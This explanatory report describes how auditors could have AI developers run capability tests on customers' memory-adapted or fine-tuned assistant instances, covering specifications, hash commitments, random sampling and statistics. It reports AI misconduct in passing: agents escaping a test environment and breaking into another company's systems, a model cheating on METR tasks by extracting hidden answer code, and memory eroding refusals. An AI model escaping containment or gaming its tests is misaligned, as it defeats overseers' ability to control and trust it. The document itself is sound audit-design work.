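# Auditor-written capability tests run by AI developers on customers' adapted systems, and how to check the reported results

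## Why an auditor would hand the test to the developer

A capability test measures what an AI system can do by scoring its answers to a set of questions or tasks. Developers of large AI models run these tests before release, and outside organisations sometimes run more, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. The scores support a safety case, the developer's written argument that the system is safe enough to put into use.

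The tests behind a safety case cover the base model, which is the model as released, before any customer's use has changed its behaviour. Each customer works with an instance, a working copy with its own settings and stored state. An instance becomes an adapted instance when memory, stored documents, fine-tuning or continued training changes its behaviour. An outside auditor who wants to know whether the safety case still holds for adapted instances usually cannot reach them. One way round this is a developer-run test, in which the auditor writes the test and the developer runs it on customers' instances and reports the results.

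### How a deployed assistant comes to differ from its base model

An assistant with memory saves notes about past work and reads them back when a new task looks related. Customers can also load manuals, records or code, and software adds the relevant passages to each request. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numerical values that training sets, so emptying the store should restore the base model's behaviour. Fine-tuning does change the weights, because it trains the model further on examples the customer supplies. Under continued training, the weights keep changing while the system is in use. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), resetting a system whose weights have changed cannot simply mean deleting a database. A tester needs a copy of the altered weights as well as the notes.

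Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, measured how much memory alone affects an agent's scores. They built 18 simulated applications, including a cinema booking system and a cloud data warehouse, and wrote 352 tasks for them, grouped in streams of 16 to 32. Each of 20 models went through every stream twice, with the same starting state, tools and budgets. The agent kept its notes, saved skills and searchable history from task to task on one pass, while the researchers wiped them between tasks on the other. On a scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 25.86 without the memory and 77.50 with it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 21.94 to 74.98 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 25.86 to 81.12. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, rose only from 0.09 to 14.96, and the smallest model's score barely changed.

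The agents' notes concerned the same applications that the tasks used, so large gains are to be expected, and these results give no reason to think that a law firm's notes would add fifty points to a virology score. The study also involved no real customers. It does show that the same weights can produce very different scores depending on what the instance has stored. The difference varies so much between models that no auditor could apply a standard correction to the base model's score. It also varies over time. The researchers changed the applications without notice at 26 points in the streams, and on the first tasks that a change affected, GPT-6 Astra with its memory averaged 42.11.

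Memory can also weaken safeguards that a base-model test credited to the developer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after it had accumulated memory, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found a milder version of the same trend with no attacker and no harmful requests in the history. They used a method close to what an auditor would want. At intervals they froze an office assistant's memory, ran the same 40 probes against the frozen copy without saving anything from the probes, and compared the answers with those of the same model without memory. With memory designs that search widely through old material, memory caused violations such as leaks of private information on roughly 30% to 50% of probes in the synthetic histories.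 The researchers caution that these rates depend on their choice of probes and do not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a violation.

Testing on a snapshot, a frozen copy of an instance's state at a stated time, leaves the live instance untouched. The fixed probes matter just as much. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted violations over time in one real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the count rose for agents both with and without memory because the emails themselves were growing more sensitive. A developer who tracks complaints or incidents over time could likewise mistake a change in the inputs for a change in the system.

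An auditor also can't wait for a new version number before retesting. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) covers, an agent's performance changed outside the recorded production releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Users also alter their behaviour in response to a system and find uses for it that nobody tested before deployment, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

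### Why the auditor cannot simply log in

Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical practice's assistant that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. An auditor who opened that instance could read all of it, and neither the patient nor the practice agreed to that. The practice's contract with the developer will normally restrict who may see its data, and the developer cannot waive that restriction on the practice's behalf. A business customer's instance may also hold trade secrets. The developer has its own secrets to protect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary query access can let an outsider extract training data or work out characteristics of the model.

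Developers give outside evaluators limited access even when no customer's data is at stake. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get only black-box access, so they can send queries and read outputs but cannot look inside the model, and that they get days rather than weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A developer that gives outsiders so little access after a serious incident is unlikely to open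 its customers' accounts for a routine check.

An auditor could avoid involving customers by creating adapted instances in a laboratory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this with two invented office histories of about 4,000 interactions each. This method gives the auditor full control and is probably better for learning how memory changes behaviour. But it cannot show how many real instances have passed a given level, because nobody outside the developer knows what the real histories contain or how much they vary. As a compromise, the auditor could test the instances of customers who volunteer, though they may differ from customers who refuse.

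### Sending the test to the instances

The remaining option is to send the test to the adapted instances instead of bringing the instances to the auditor. This follows a familiar idea in privacy work, "bring the code to the data," in which an analyst sends a program to wherever the records are stored, the program runs there, and only the answer leaves. Software for this kind of remote execution exists. Here, the auditor writes the test and judges the outcome, while the developer holds the instances and runs the test. The customer owns the data inside an instance and has an interest in making sure that nobody reads it and that nothing disturbs the live assistant.

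The work falls into seven steps:

1. **Specify.** The auditor writes the test specification, the full written instructions: items, software harness (the program that feeds items to the system and collects its answers), settings, scoring rules and what to report.
2. **Draw.** The developer supplies a sampling frame, the complete list of instances from which to pick those for testing, and someone draws a sample from it.
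3. **Run.** The developer takes a snapshot of each drawn instance and runs the test on the snapshot.
4. **Aggregate.** The developer combines the scores into an aggregate result: a count, average or distribution over many instances, with no single customer's data in it.
5. **Attest.** The developer signs an attestation, a statement that stated facts about the test and its results are true.
6. **Check.** The auditor makes spot checks, each covering a randomly or deliberately chosen part of what the developer reported. One form of check is re-execution, which means running a reported test again to see whether the same result comes out.
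7. **Penalise.** A contract or a regulator imposes a cost for false or missing results.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about having developers run auditors' tests. It distinguishes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is controlling the computers, data and model access the test needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the outside institutions those evaluators depended on were not necessarily the subject of the test. A developer that runs the auditor's test controls the infrastructure and is also being tested, which ought to make independence even harder to achieve. The argument for going ahead anyway is that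 the auditor would otherwise have no figures from real instances.

### An invented example, and what the auditor does not see

Suppose a developer serves 200,000 customer instances with persistent memory. An auditor has a 100-item test of some dangerous capability, and the base model scores 40%. Under the developer's safety case, scores up to 55% are acceptable. The safety margin, the gap between the base model's score and that limit, is 15 points. An instance that scores above 55% is an exceedance. The developer claims that under 1% of its instances, or fewer than 2,000, are exceedances. It tests 300 and reports finding none.

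The auditor now holds one line of text: 300 tested, no exceedance. Three things behind that line are out of sight.

The auditor does not see which instances the developer tested. If the 300 were mostly new accounts with nearly empty memories, they would behave much like the base model and score near 40%. This could happen without any dishonesty, for example if an engineer skipped the largest memory stores because they are slow to copy and so left out the instances most likely to have changed.

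The auditor does not see whether the test ran as written. The developer might have switched memory off during the run, set a shorter time limit, or scored refusals differently. The scoring of refusals alone can decide the outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes that base model's tests and safeguards, gives two scores for a set of questions on hands-on biological knowledge. The model beat the experts' 80% mark if refusals counted as successes and fell below it if they did not. In the invented example, an instance that answers 50 items correctly and refuses 8 scores 50% if refusals count as failures and 58% if they count as successes, and only the second score is an exceedance.

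The auditor also does not see whether the developer reported every result. The developer could have tested 320 instances, discarded 20 as failed runs and reported on the other 300. Some runs do fail, so discarding 20 does not prove that the developer hid anything, but an exceedance among them would have changed the report.

Research suggests that tampering is hard to detect from outside. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and measured how well an auditor could detect the switch. Access to the model's internals made the decisive difference. Extra queries or computing power could not make up for its absence, as they could in a test for unfairness between groups. Small classifiers are very different from a commercial assistant, but the simulated auditor at least saw individual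 responses, while the auditor in the invented example sees only a total.

### Hash commitments

A hash function helps with part of this. It is a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, 64 of them for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or make another file that matches. A party can therefore make a hash commitment by publishing the string early and keeping the file private. Anyone who sees the file later can tell whether it has changed by comparing its string with the published one.

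In the invented example, the developer could publish the hash of its list of 200,000 instance numbers before the auditor announces the random rule for drawing 300 of them. If a checker later sees the list, they can hash it again, and a mismatch would reveal that someone had edited it after the draw. The auditor can likewise publish a hash of the scoring rules, so that neither side can later dispute the pass mark. If a file is short or predictable, the party committing to it first adds a long random string. Otherwise, anyone could hash all 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100, for example, and see which one matches.

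A hash commitment can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true. If the developer had left 50,000 heavily used instances off the list before computing the hash, every later check of the hash would still succeed.

### How close current practice comes

Developers already run outsiders' tests on their own base models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that were not in the model's training data. All the models in the comparison scored above the median expert's 22.1%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists a related practice among its members, in which outside specialists design tests for a developer's internal use. It also recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

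In other cases, outside evaluators run the tests themselves. Irregular, a security firm, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.4 Thinking on simulated cyberattacks, allowing it up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and Apollo Research tested a near-final version for deceptive behaviour. Evaluators with black-box access typically work through an API, which lets their software send queries to a model on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

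Under both arrangements, once a base model is on sale, a sceptic can buy access and repeat at least a rough version of the test, even if the filters on the public product hide some of what the model can do. This check is not available for adapted instances, because nobody can buy access to another customer's instance.

The system card also describes a test closer to real use. OpenAI took de-identified conversations from recent traffic to an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It then estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. But OpenAI designed this test itself, and the test measured rule-breaking rather than capability and put a new base model into old conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to faithfully reconstruct the range of contexts and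 environments in which people use its models, whereas a test on snapshots would start from those contexts.

As of late November 2026, a brief search had found no public case of an outside group's capability test being run on real customers' adapted instances. That is weak evidence that none exists, since a confidentiality agreement could easily cover one, but the research literature points the same way. *The Memory Trap* (2026) showed harmless past interactions leading agents into harmful behaviour later, such as skipping confirmation before high-stakes actions, but its experiments used scenarios that the researchers had mostly designed themselves. It lists testing deployed memory systems, with real users and long histories, as future work.

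## Writing a test that someone else will run

An auditor who runs a test in person can fix problems as they come up, such as an ambiguous question or a program that crashes on every tenth item. If a developer will run the test instead, the auditor has to decide in advance how to handle such problems and write those decisions into the test specification. The developer's engineers, who work for the company being tested, will settle anything the specification leaves open.

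### What the specification has to settle

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It addresses evaluators who run tests themselves, but nearly all the choices it asks them to record also belong in a specification for someone else. In the invented example, the auditor might write:

| Entry | Invented specification |
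|---|---|
| Claim | On the snapshot date, fewer than 1% of instances would score above 55% |
| Items | 100 tasks, each with a short answer that a program can check |
| Harness | The auditor's program; the instance can read its stored memory but saves nothing from the test |
| Tools | Python, without internet access |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens per task, not counting text loaded from memory; 4 GB of RAM guaranteed, 12 GB maximum |
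| Attempts | One per task, at the highest reasoning effort the customer can select |
| Safety filters | One full run with filters on, one with filters off |
| Crashes | Repeat the task once; record a second crash as a crash |
| Refusals and cheating | Count both as failures in the main score; report how many of each |
| Report | Totals for each outcome, and the number of exceedances under each scoring rule |
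| Control | 20 copies of the base model with empty memory, in the same week, under the same settings |

The claim comes first because the other entries depend on it. "Under 1% of instances exceed 55%" could refer to what customers get from the product as sold, with its safety filters running, or to what an instance can do once someone bypasses them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need a version without safeguards to measure the upper limit of a model's ability. Adapted instances are also worth testing both with and without safeguards because memory can make an assistant refuse less. An instance that beats the base model only with safeguards on has probably become more willing to answer, while one that also beats it with them off is probably more capable.

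Switching off a filter does not undo a model's training to refuse. If an instance differs from the base model only in its stored notes, the developer could attach a copy of those notes to a version of the model that never had that training. This does not work for fine-tuned instances, because the same weights hold both the customer's changes and the refusal training.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research institute Epoch AI, sets an exact budget for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. A model may use 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. It has to answer once it reaches 660,000, and it scores zero if it submits nothing. The budget counts tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, which is harmless for a base model but would distort the results of adapted instances. An assistant that loads pages of a firm's old files with every request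 would reach the limit sooner and score lower for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

Hardware limits can affect results on tasks in which the model runs programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running one Claude model under six different resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks carried out in a working computer environment. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail with strict limits and 0.5% with no limits, and the model's success rate was 6 points higher with no limits. Up to three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to solve new tasks, for instance by installing software packages that had been too large before. Anthropic recommends that test writers state a guaranteed amount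 and a separate ceiling for each task. In the invented example, where the safety margin is 15 points, a tight ceiling could lower the score by 6 points without anyone changing an answer.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so it scored 13% on each run and 17% if a success in either counted. Someone who wants to misuse an assistant can ask it the same thing many times, so the safety case should state how many attempts its 55% limit assumes.

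The auditor also has to find faulty items before sending the test, because the developer may not notice them and has no reason to look. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points. The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, which is good enough for a leaderboard, but a 12-point rise could take an instance from 50% to 62% and past a fixed pass mark. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of its FrontierMath problems, despite years of expert effort, and published corrections in June 2026. A trial run on the base model, with someone reading the transcripts, would catch many such faults.

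### How the scoring rule can change the answer

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

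METR usually counts a task as failed if the model cheated on it, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding those tasks raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far outside the range METR's tasks can measure. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model.

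METR had the transcripts and could check for cheating itself. In a developer-run test, the developer checks, so the specification has to define cheating, prescribe a method for detecting it and set the exact wording of the prompts, which METR believes can also influence how often a model cheats. The auditor then has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. The usual rule gives them no credit, which may be wrong for a safety claim. In a test of hacking skill, a model that breaks into the scoring program has arguably demonstrated that skill.

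Suppose an instance in the invented example solves 50 of the 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 10. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 55.6% if the developer drops the cheated tasks, and 60% if they count as successes. The instance is an exceedance under the last two rules. The auditor must ask for the number of exceedances under each rule before the run, because nobody can work out these numbers afterwards from a total of 300 instances.

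The same applies to anything else the auditor will want to know later. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has recalibrated time and hardware limits, and the remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that exceeded the permitted length. A report that counts both only as wrong answers would hide two different problems. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 published evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described their context. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. A report form with blanks for the hardware, software version, dates, staff involved and every departure from the instructions would at least make omissions visible.

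### Measurement error and the control run

Even a flawless run produces a noisy score. If an instance has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the number it solves will vary around 40 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. Roughly one run in twenty will differ from 40 by ten or more.

The noise matters most near the limit. An instance with a true score of 56% exceeds the tolerated level, but on 100 tasks it will score 55% or lower about 46% of the time, and the developer will then correctly report that it passed. The table gives the chance of such a miss for other true scores and longer tests.

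| True score | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 46% | 36% | 27% |
| 60% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 65% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Using 400 items would greatly improve detection of instances at 60%. At 56%, even 1,000 items would leave more than a quarter of instances undetected, and cutting that share to 5% would take nearly 7,000. Setting an alarm below the limit takes less testing. If every instance that scores above 47% on the 100 tasks goes on to a second, longer test with new items, only about 4% of instances truly at 56% would not be sent on. However, there would be false alarms, because around 6% of instances that still perform exactly like the base model would also score above 47%, or about 19 in a sample of 300.

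False alarms occur at the 55% line too. Even if all 300 instances had a true score of 40%, there would be nearly a one in four chance that at least one of them scored above 55% by luck. The specification therefore needs a rule for retests, and the developer should report both scores. Otherwise, it could retest only the instances that scored above 55%, report only the second score, and clear almost half of those whose true score is 56%.

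These figures assume that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Repeating the same 100 tasks would show more precisely how well an instance does on those tasks, but not whether they represent the capability well. In a report announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards agency, used data from 22 models on three benchmarks to estimate accuracy beyond the particular items tested and the difficulty of each item. Agents that work through many steps also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

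Noise of this kind averages out over many instances, but a fault in the developer's set-up doesn't, because it pushes every score the same way. According to NAAIMES, models sometimes run in a degraded state because of software bugs, wrongly formatted prompts or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing. It recommends comparing early results with scores that others have published. Nobody has published a score for a law firm's assistant, so the comparison has to use the base model instead. The developer runs the whole specification on copies of the base model with empty memory, and the auditor compares the result with scores from its own runs of that model.

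One control copy would be too few. If the auditor measured a score of 40% and the single copy scored 33%, chance could easily explain the gap. With 20 copies, the standard deviation of their average score falls to about 1.1 points, so a 7-point gap would mean that something in the setup was lowering scores.

The auditor can't tell from an empty control whether the developer switched customers' memories off, because a base model has no memories to lose. The auditor could add a control with memory by writing notes relevant to the tasks, measuring how much they raise the base model's score, and asking the developer to run some copies loaded with the same notes. If the notes add 20 points when the auditor runs the test and nothing when the developer does, the developer's harness is probably not reading memory. Both controls are good at catching mistakes, but a dishonest developer would know which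 copies were controls and could run only those properly.

### The developer sees the questions

The developer needs the items to run the test. If it gets them early, it could train the model on them, choose the filter settings that give the best-looking result, or arrange special treatment for those 100 tasks. In most disputes about leaked test items, the worry is that a developer will inflate its score. But a developer that wants to show that its instances lack a dangerous capability would prefer a low score, which is easier to fake. It could train the model to refuse those tasks or add a filter that recognises them.

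The best-known dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI presented in November 2024. Many people understood that its problems would stay private. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and, according to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, were told not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that other companies' models and OpenAI's own GPT-4 scored under 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the work only after this announcement. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

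Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said there was a verbal agreement not to train on the material. Commenters replied that no outsider could check this and that training was not the only concern. A developer that can run a test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between designs, and so improve its result without training on any of the items. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a set of problems OpenAI had never seen, which was still being prepared.

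Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and that it would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them. Epoch also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions to a later collection of unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath*, and has committed to offer that access uniformly and never exclusively to one company.

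When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. On the hardest tier, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The comparison gives no good evidence that OpenAI misused its access, but it is a weak test, because with only 53 problems held back in the main set, chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 15 points.

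Withholding the solutions makes it harder for a developer to inflate its score. It helps much less in an audit of dangerous capabilities, because a developer can make a model fail without knowing the solutions. It still takes little effort. The developer can publish a hash commitment to the file of answers its instances gave, and the auditor then releases the answer key so that the developer can score the file. The developer therefore doesn't have the right answers during the run.

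The auditor could instead hold back whole tasks from the same pool and run them on the base model through the public API. If the base model did much worse on the tasks the developer had received than on the held-back ones, special treatment would be one explanation. With 100 tasks in each set, the gap would again have to be around 14 points to stand out. Each query would also send a held-back task to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it.

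Using each item only once means that whatever the developer learns from one round is of little use in the next, but new items are expensive to write. A commenter on the forum post said Epoch had advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem and put the benchmark's total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. At $300 to $1,000 each, 100 new items every quarter would cost $120,000 to $400,000 a year in authors' fees alone. Evaluators also need items for development. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of items for the final test and using most of the others to tune prompts and settings. A final set of 100 then implies 330 to 500 items in all, though a tuning set might last several rounds.

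Auditors can get more test items by generating variants. A program can change the numbers in a calculation, or the names and layout of a computer network that the model has to break into. Variants are easy to produce, but they differ in difficulty. An instance that would score 58% on one batch would score 53% on a batch that is 5 points harder, so the base-model control has to run on the same batch for the auditor to measure the shift. Some subjects hardly allow variants, because a question about how to fix a particular laboratory procedure has the same answer however the auditor words it. A developer that trained its model to fail one version would probably lower the model's score on the others too.

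With late release, the auditor sends the items only after the developer has taken its snapshots and published hash commitments to them. The developer then has perhaps 48 hours to return the results, and it cannot train the frozen copies on the items without changing their hashes. It could still run something other than the frozen copies, or put a new filter in front of them. The short deadline can also leave an honest developer no time to fix a fault in the harness. Sending ten practice items a few weeks earlier would let both sides find most of the faults. For a first audit, the best combination is probably late release with new items, with variants to follow once the auditor has data on how much their difficulty varies.

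### How much secrecy an auditor can expect

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from evaluators. They want auditors to be able to hide their methods as well as their test items, and compare the risk of a developer gaming the test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise an official test, and reduced the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some developers offer to keep no record of a customer's queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

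One proposed remedy is a neutral intermediary that holds both the test items and the system. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a related approach, in which the US agency tests models on data their developers have not seen. Using an intermediary is workable for a base model, at least if the developer agrees. For customers' instances, it would mean moving their stored files to the intermediary, which developer-run tests are meant to avoid.

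Keeping the method secret from the developer may make even ordinary evaluations less effective. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can instead give evaluators more access and information, and that independence is worth some loss of efficiency. That reply is less convincing when the developer runs the test, because the auditor depends on the developer's engineers to make it work at all.

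Customers have the strongest reason to object to a secret method, because the auditor's harness will run next to their stored files, and a faulty or malicious harness could copy those files into its results. The developer's security staff therefore need to read the harness, settings and report format well before the run. The 100 tasks can stay secret until the snapshots exist, provided that the harness only passes them to the model as text and never executes them as code.

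## Choosing which customer instances to test

In the invented example, the developer tested 300 of its 200,000 instances and reported that none scored above the tolerated 55%. Suppose 10,000 instances would score above that limit, all of them among the 20,000 with the largest memories. A random sample of 300 would miss all of them about once in five million attempts. If the developer instead takes its 300 from the other 180,000, it will find none of them, even though its report is truthful.

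Research on fairness audits suggests that an outsider would struggle to notice if a developer chose instances that gave a favorable result. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara wrote an algorithm that picks a fair-looking subset from an unfair set of decisions, and found the subset hard to tell from an honest sample (*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, 2019). *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reports that larger samples leave much less room for this kind of manipulation, but that some manipulated samples still pass statistical checks, especially if the company knows which checks the regulator uses.

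*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which covers audits of very large online platforms and search engines, requires auditors to choose the sample's size and method "without interference by the audited provider". It also gives them access to all the data they need, including personal data. An auditor who can't open customers' instances needs a way to control which ones are selected without seeing their contents.

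### A random draw that both sides can repeat

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer gives every instance in the sampling frame a meaningless code and writes the codes in a list.
2. The developer publishes a hash commitment to the list.
3. The auditor supplies a seed, a long random number that the developer could not have predicted.
4. A program joins the seed to each code, hashes the result and sorts the list by these hashes. The first 300 codes are the sample.
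5. The developer sends the auditor the list, and the auditor checks its hash and repeats step 4.

The same list and seed always give the same 300 codes, so the developer cannot replace one without the auditor noticing. If the developer knew the seed before fixing the list, it could reassign codes until the instances it wanted to hide fell outside the sample. The auditor learns little more from the list than how many instances there are.

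Colorado uses this method to check its elections. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), counties upload a hashed manifest, a list of where to find every ballot, by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll ten-sided dice at a meeting to produce a seed of at least 20 digits. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) gives the seed for that audit and links to the source code of the software that makes the draw.

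Public dice also remove a weakness in step 3, since an auditor who chooses the seed alone could tell the developer what it will be. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) replaces the dice with a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds. The developer registers its commitment with several independent servers, and the number published two rounds later determines the sample. Neither side can steer the draw as long as at least one required server is honest and too few of the network's operators collude. The researchers have tried the method only on local servers, but it should need few resources. Each entry takes about 67 bytes, so a list of 200,000 instances would fill about 13 megabytes.

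A developer could still make several commitments in secret, wait for each draw and show the auditor only the most favorable one. If exactly 1% of instances are exceedances, a single draw of 300 has a 4.9% chance of missing them all, but the chance that at least one of five draws misses them all is 22%. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues propose agreeing on a name for the audit beforehand. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the auditor queries the servers directly to see what they hold. A developer that abandons a draw fails the audit.

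### Whether the list is complete

The hash cannot reveal instances that the developer left off the list. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US body that oversees company auditors, advises drawing from a source in which the omitted items would appear. An auditor looking for unrecorded bills might sample later payments. For customer instances, such sources could include billing records and storage logs. Colorado requires counties to keep the ballot manifest independent of the voting system and to compare the number of ballot cards with the number of electronic vote records. A developer's finance department could similarly supply a count of paying accounts to compare with the list, although both figures would come from the developer.

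Customers could help check that the list is complete. If the developer publishes the codes and shows each customer its own, any customer can look for its instance on the list. If 50,000 of the 200,000 instances were missing, the chance that 20 randomly chosen customers all found their codes would be only about 0.3%. The check is weaker if the customers who do this differ from those the developer left out.

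Padding the list also distorts the result. Suppose 3,000 of the 200,000 instances are exceedances, which is 1.5%. Adding 200,000 abandoned trial accounts would cut the rate to 0.75% and bring it under the claimed limit. The test specification therefore has to define which instances belong on the list, such as all those with stored memory that handled at least 20 requests in the past 30 days. It also has to specify whether a firm whose 5,000 employees each have their own memory counts as one instance or 5,000.

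### What 300 clean results show

If a share *p* of all instances are exceedances, the chance that *n* random draws contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 instances this gives 0.994%, or 1,987 of the 200,000. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/*n*, which is 1% here. If the true rate were 1% or higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of this size would contain no exceedances. The developer's claim of under 1% therefore holds, but only just.

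| Claimed rate | Exceedances this allows among 200,000 | Instances to test, if none exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 10,000 | 59 |
| Under 1% | 2,000 | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 200 | about 3,000 |
| Under 0.01% | 20 | about 28,000 |

PCAOB uses nearly the same figures in its own example, where 60 items without a deviation support a limit of 5%.

A sample of 300 is much less likely to catch rarer exceedances. If 200 instances are exceedances, the sample will miss all of them 74% of the time, and if only one is, the chance of drawing it is 0.15%. The result supports a claim about how common exceedances are, so the safety case has to explain why up to 1,987 of them would be acceptable. Larger samples also need longer tests, because with a 100-item test, 3,000 instances no more capable than the base model would produce two or three false exceedances.

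A single exceedance among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The auditor could then ask for more instances, as Colorado does when a first sample of ballots is not convincing enough. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 473 instances in total, with no further exceedance. But if the true rate is 1%, this second chance raises the developer's probability of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. The specification should therefore fix the stages in advance and make each one somewhat larger.

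Some selected instances will produce no result. Karamuk and colleagues count them as failures, and the PCAOB ordinarily does the same in tests of a company's controls. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standard-setter, calls for a replacement when the procedure does not apply to the selected item. Both rules are useful here. If a customer closed its account before the snapshot date, the next code in the sorted list can replace that customer's instance. If the developer found an instance's files too large to copy, that instance should count as an exceedance. Three such cases among 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6%.

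### Testing more of the heavily adapted instances

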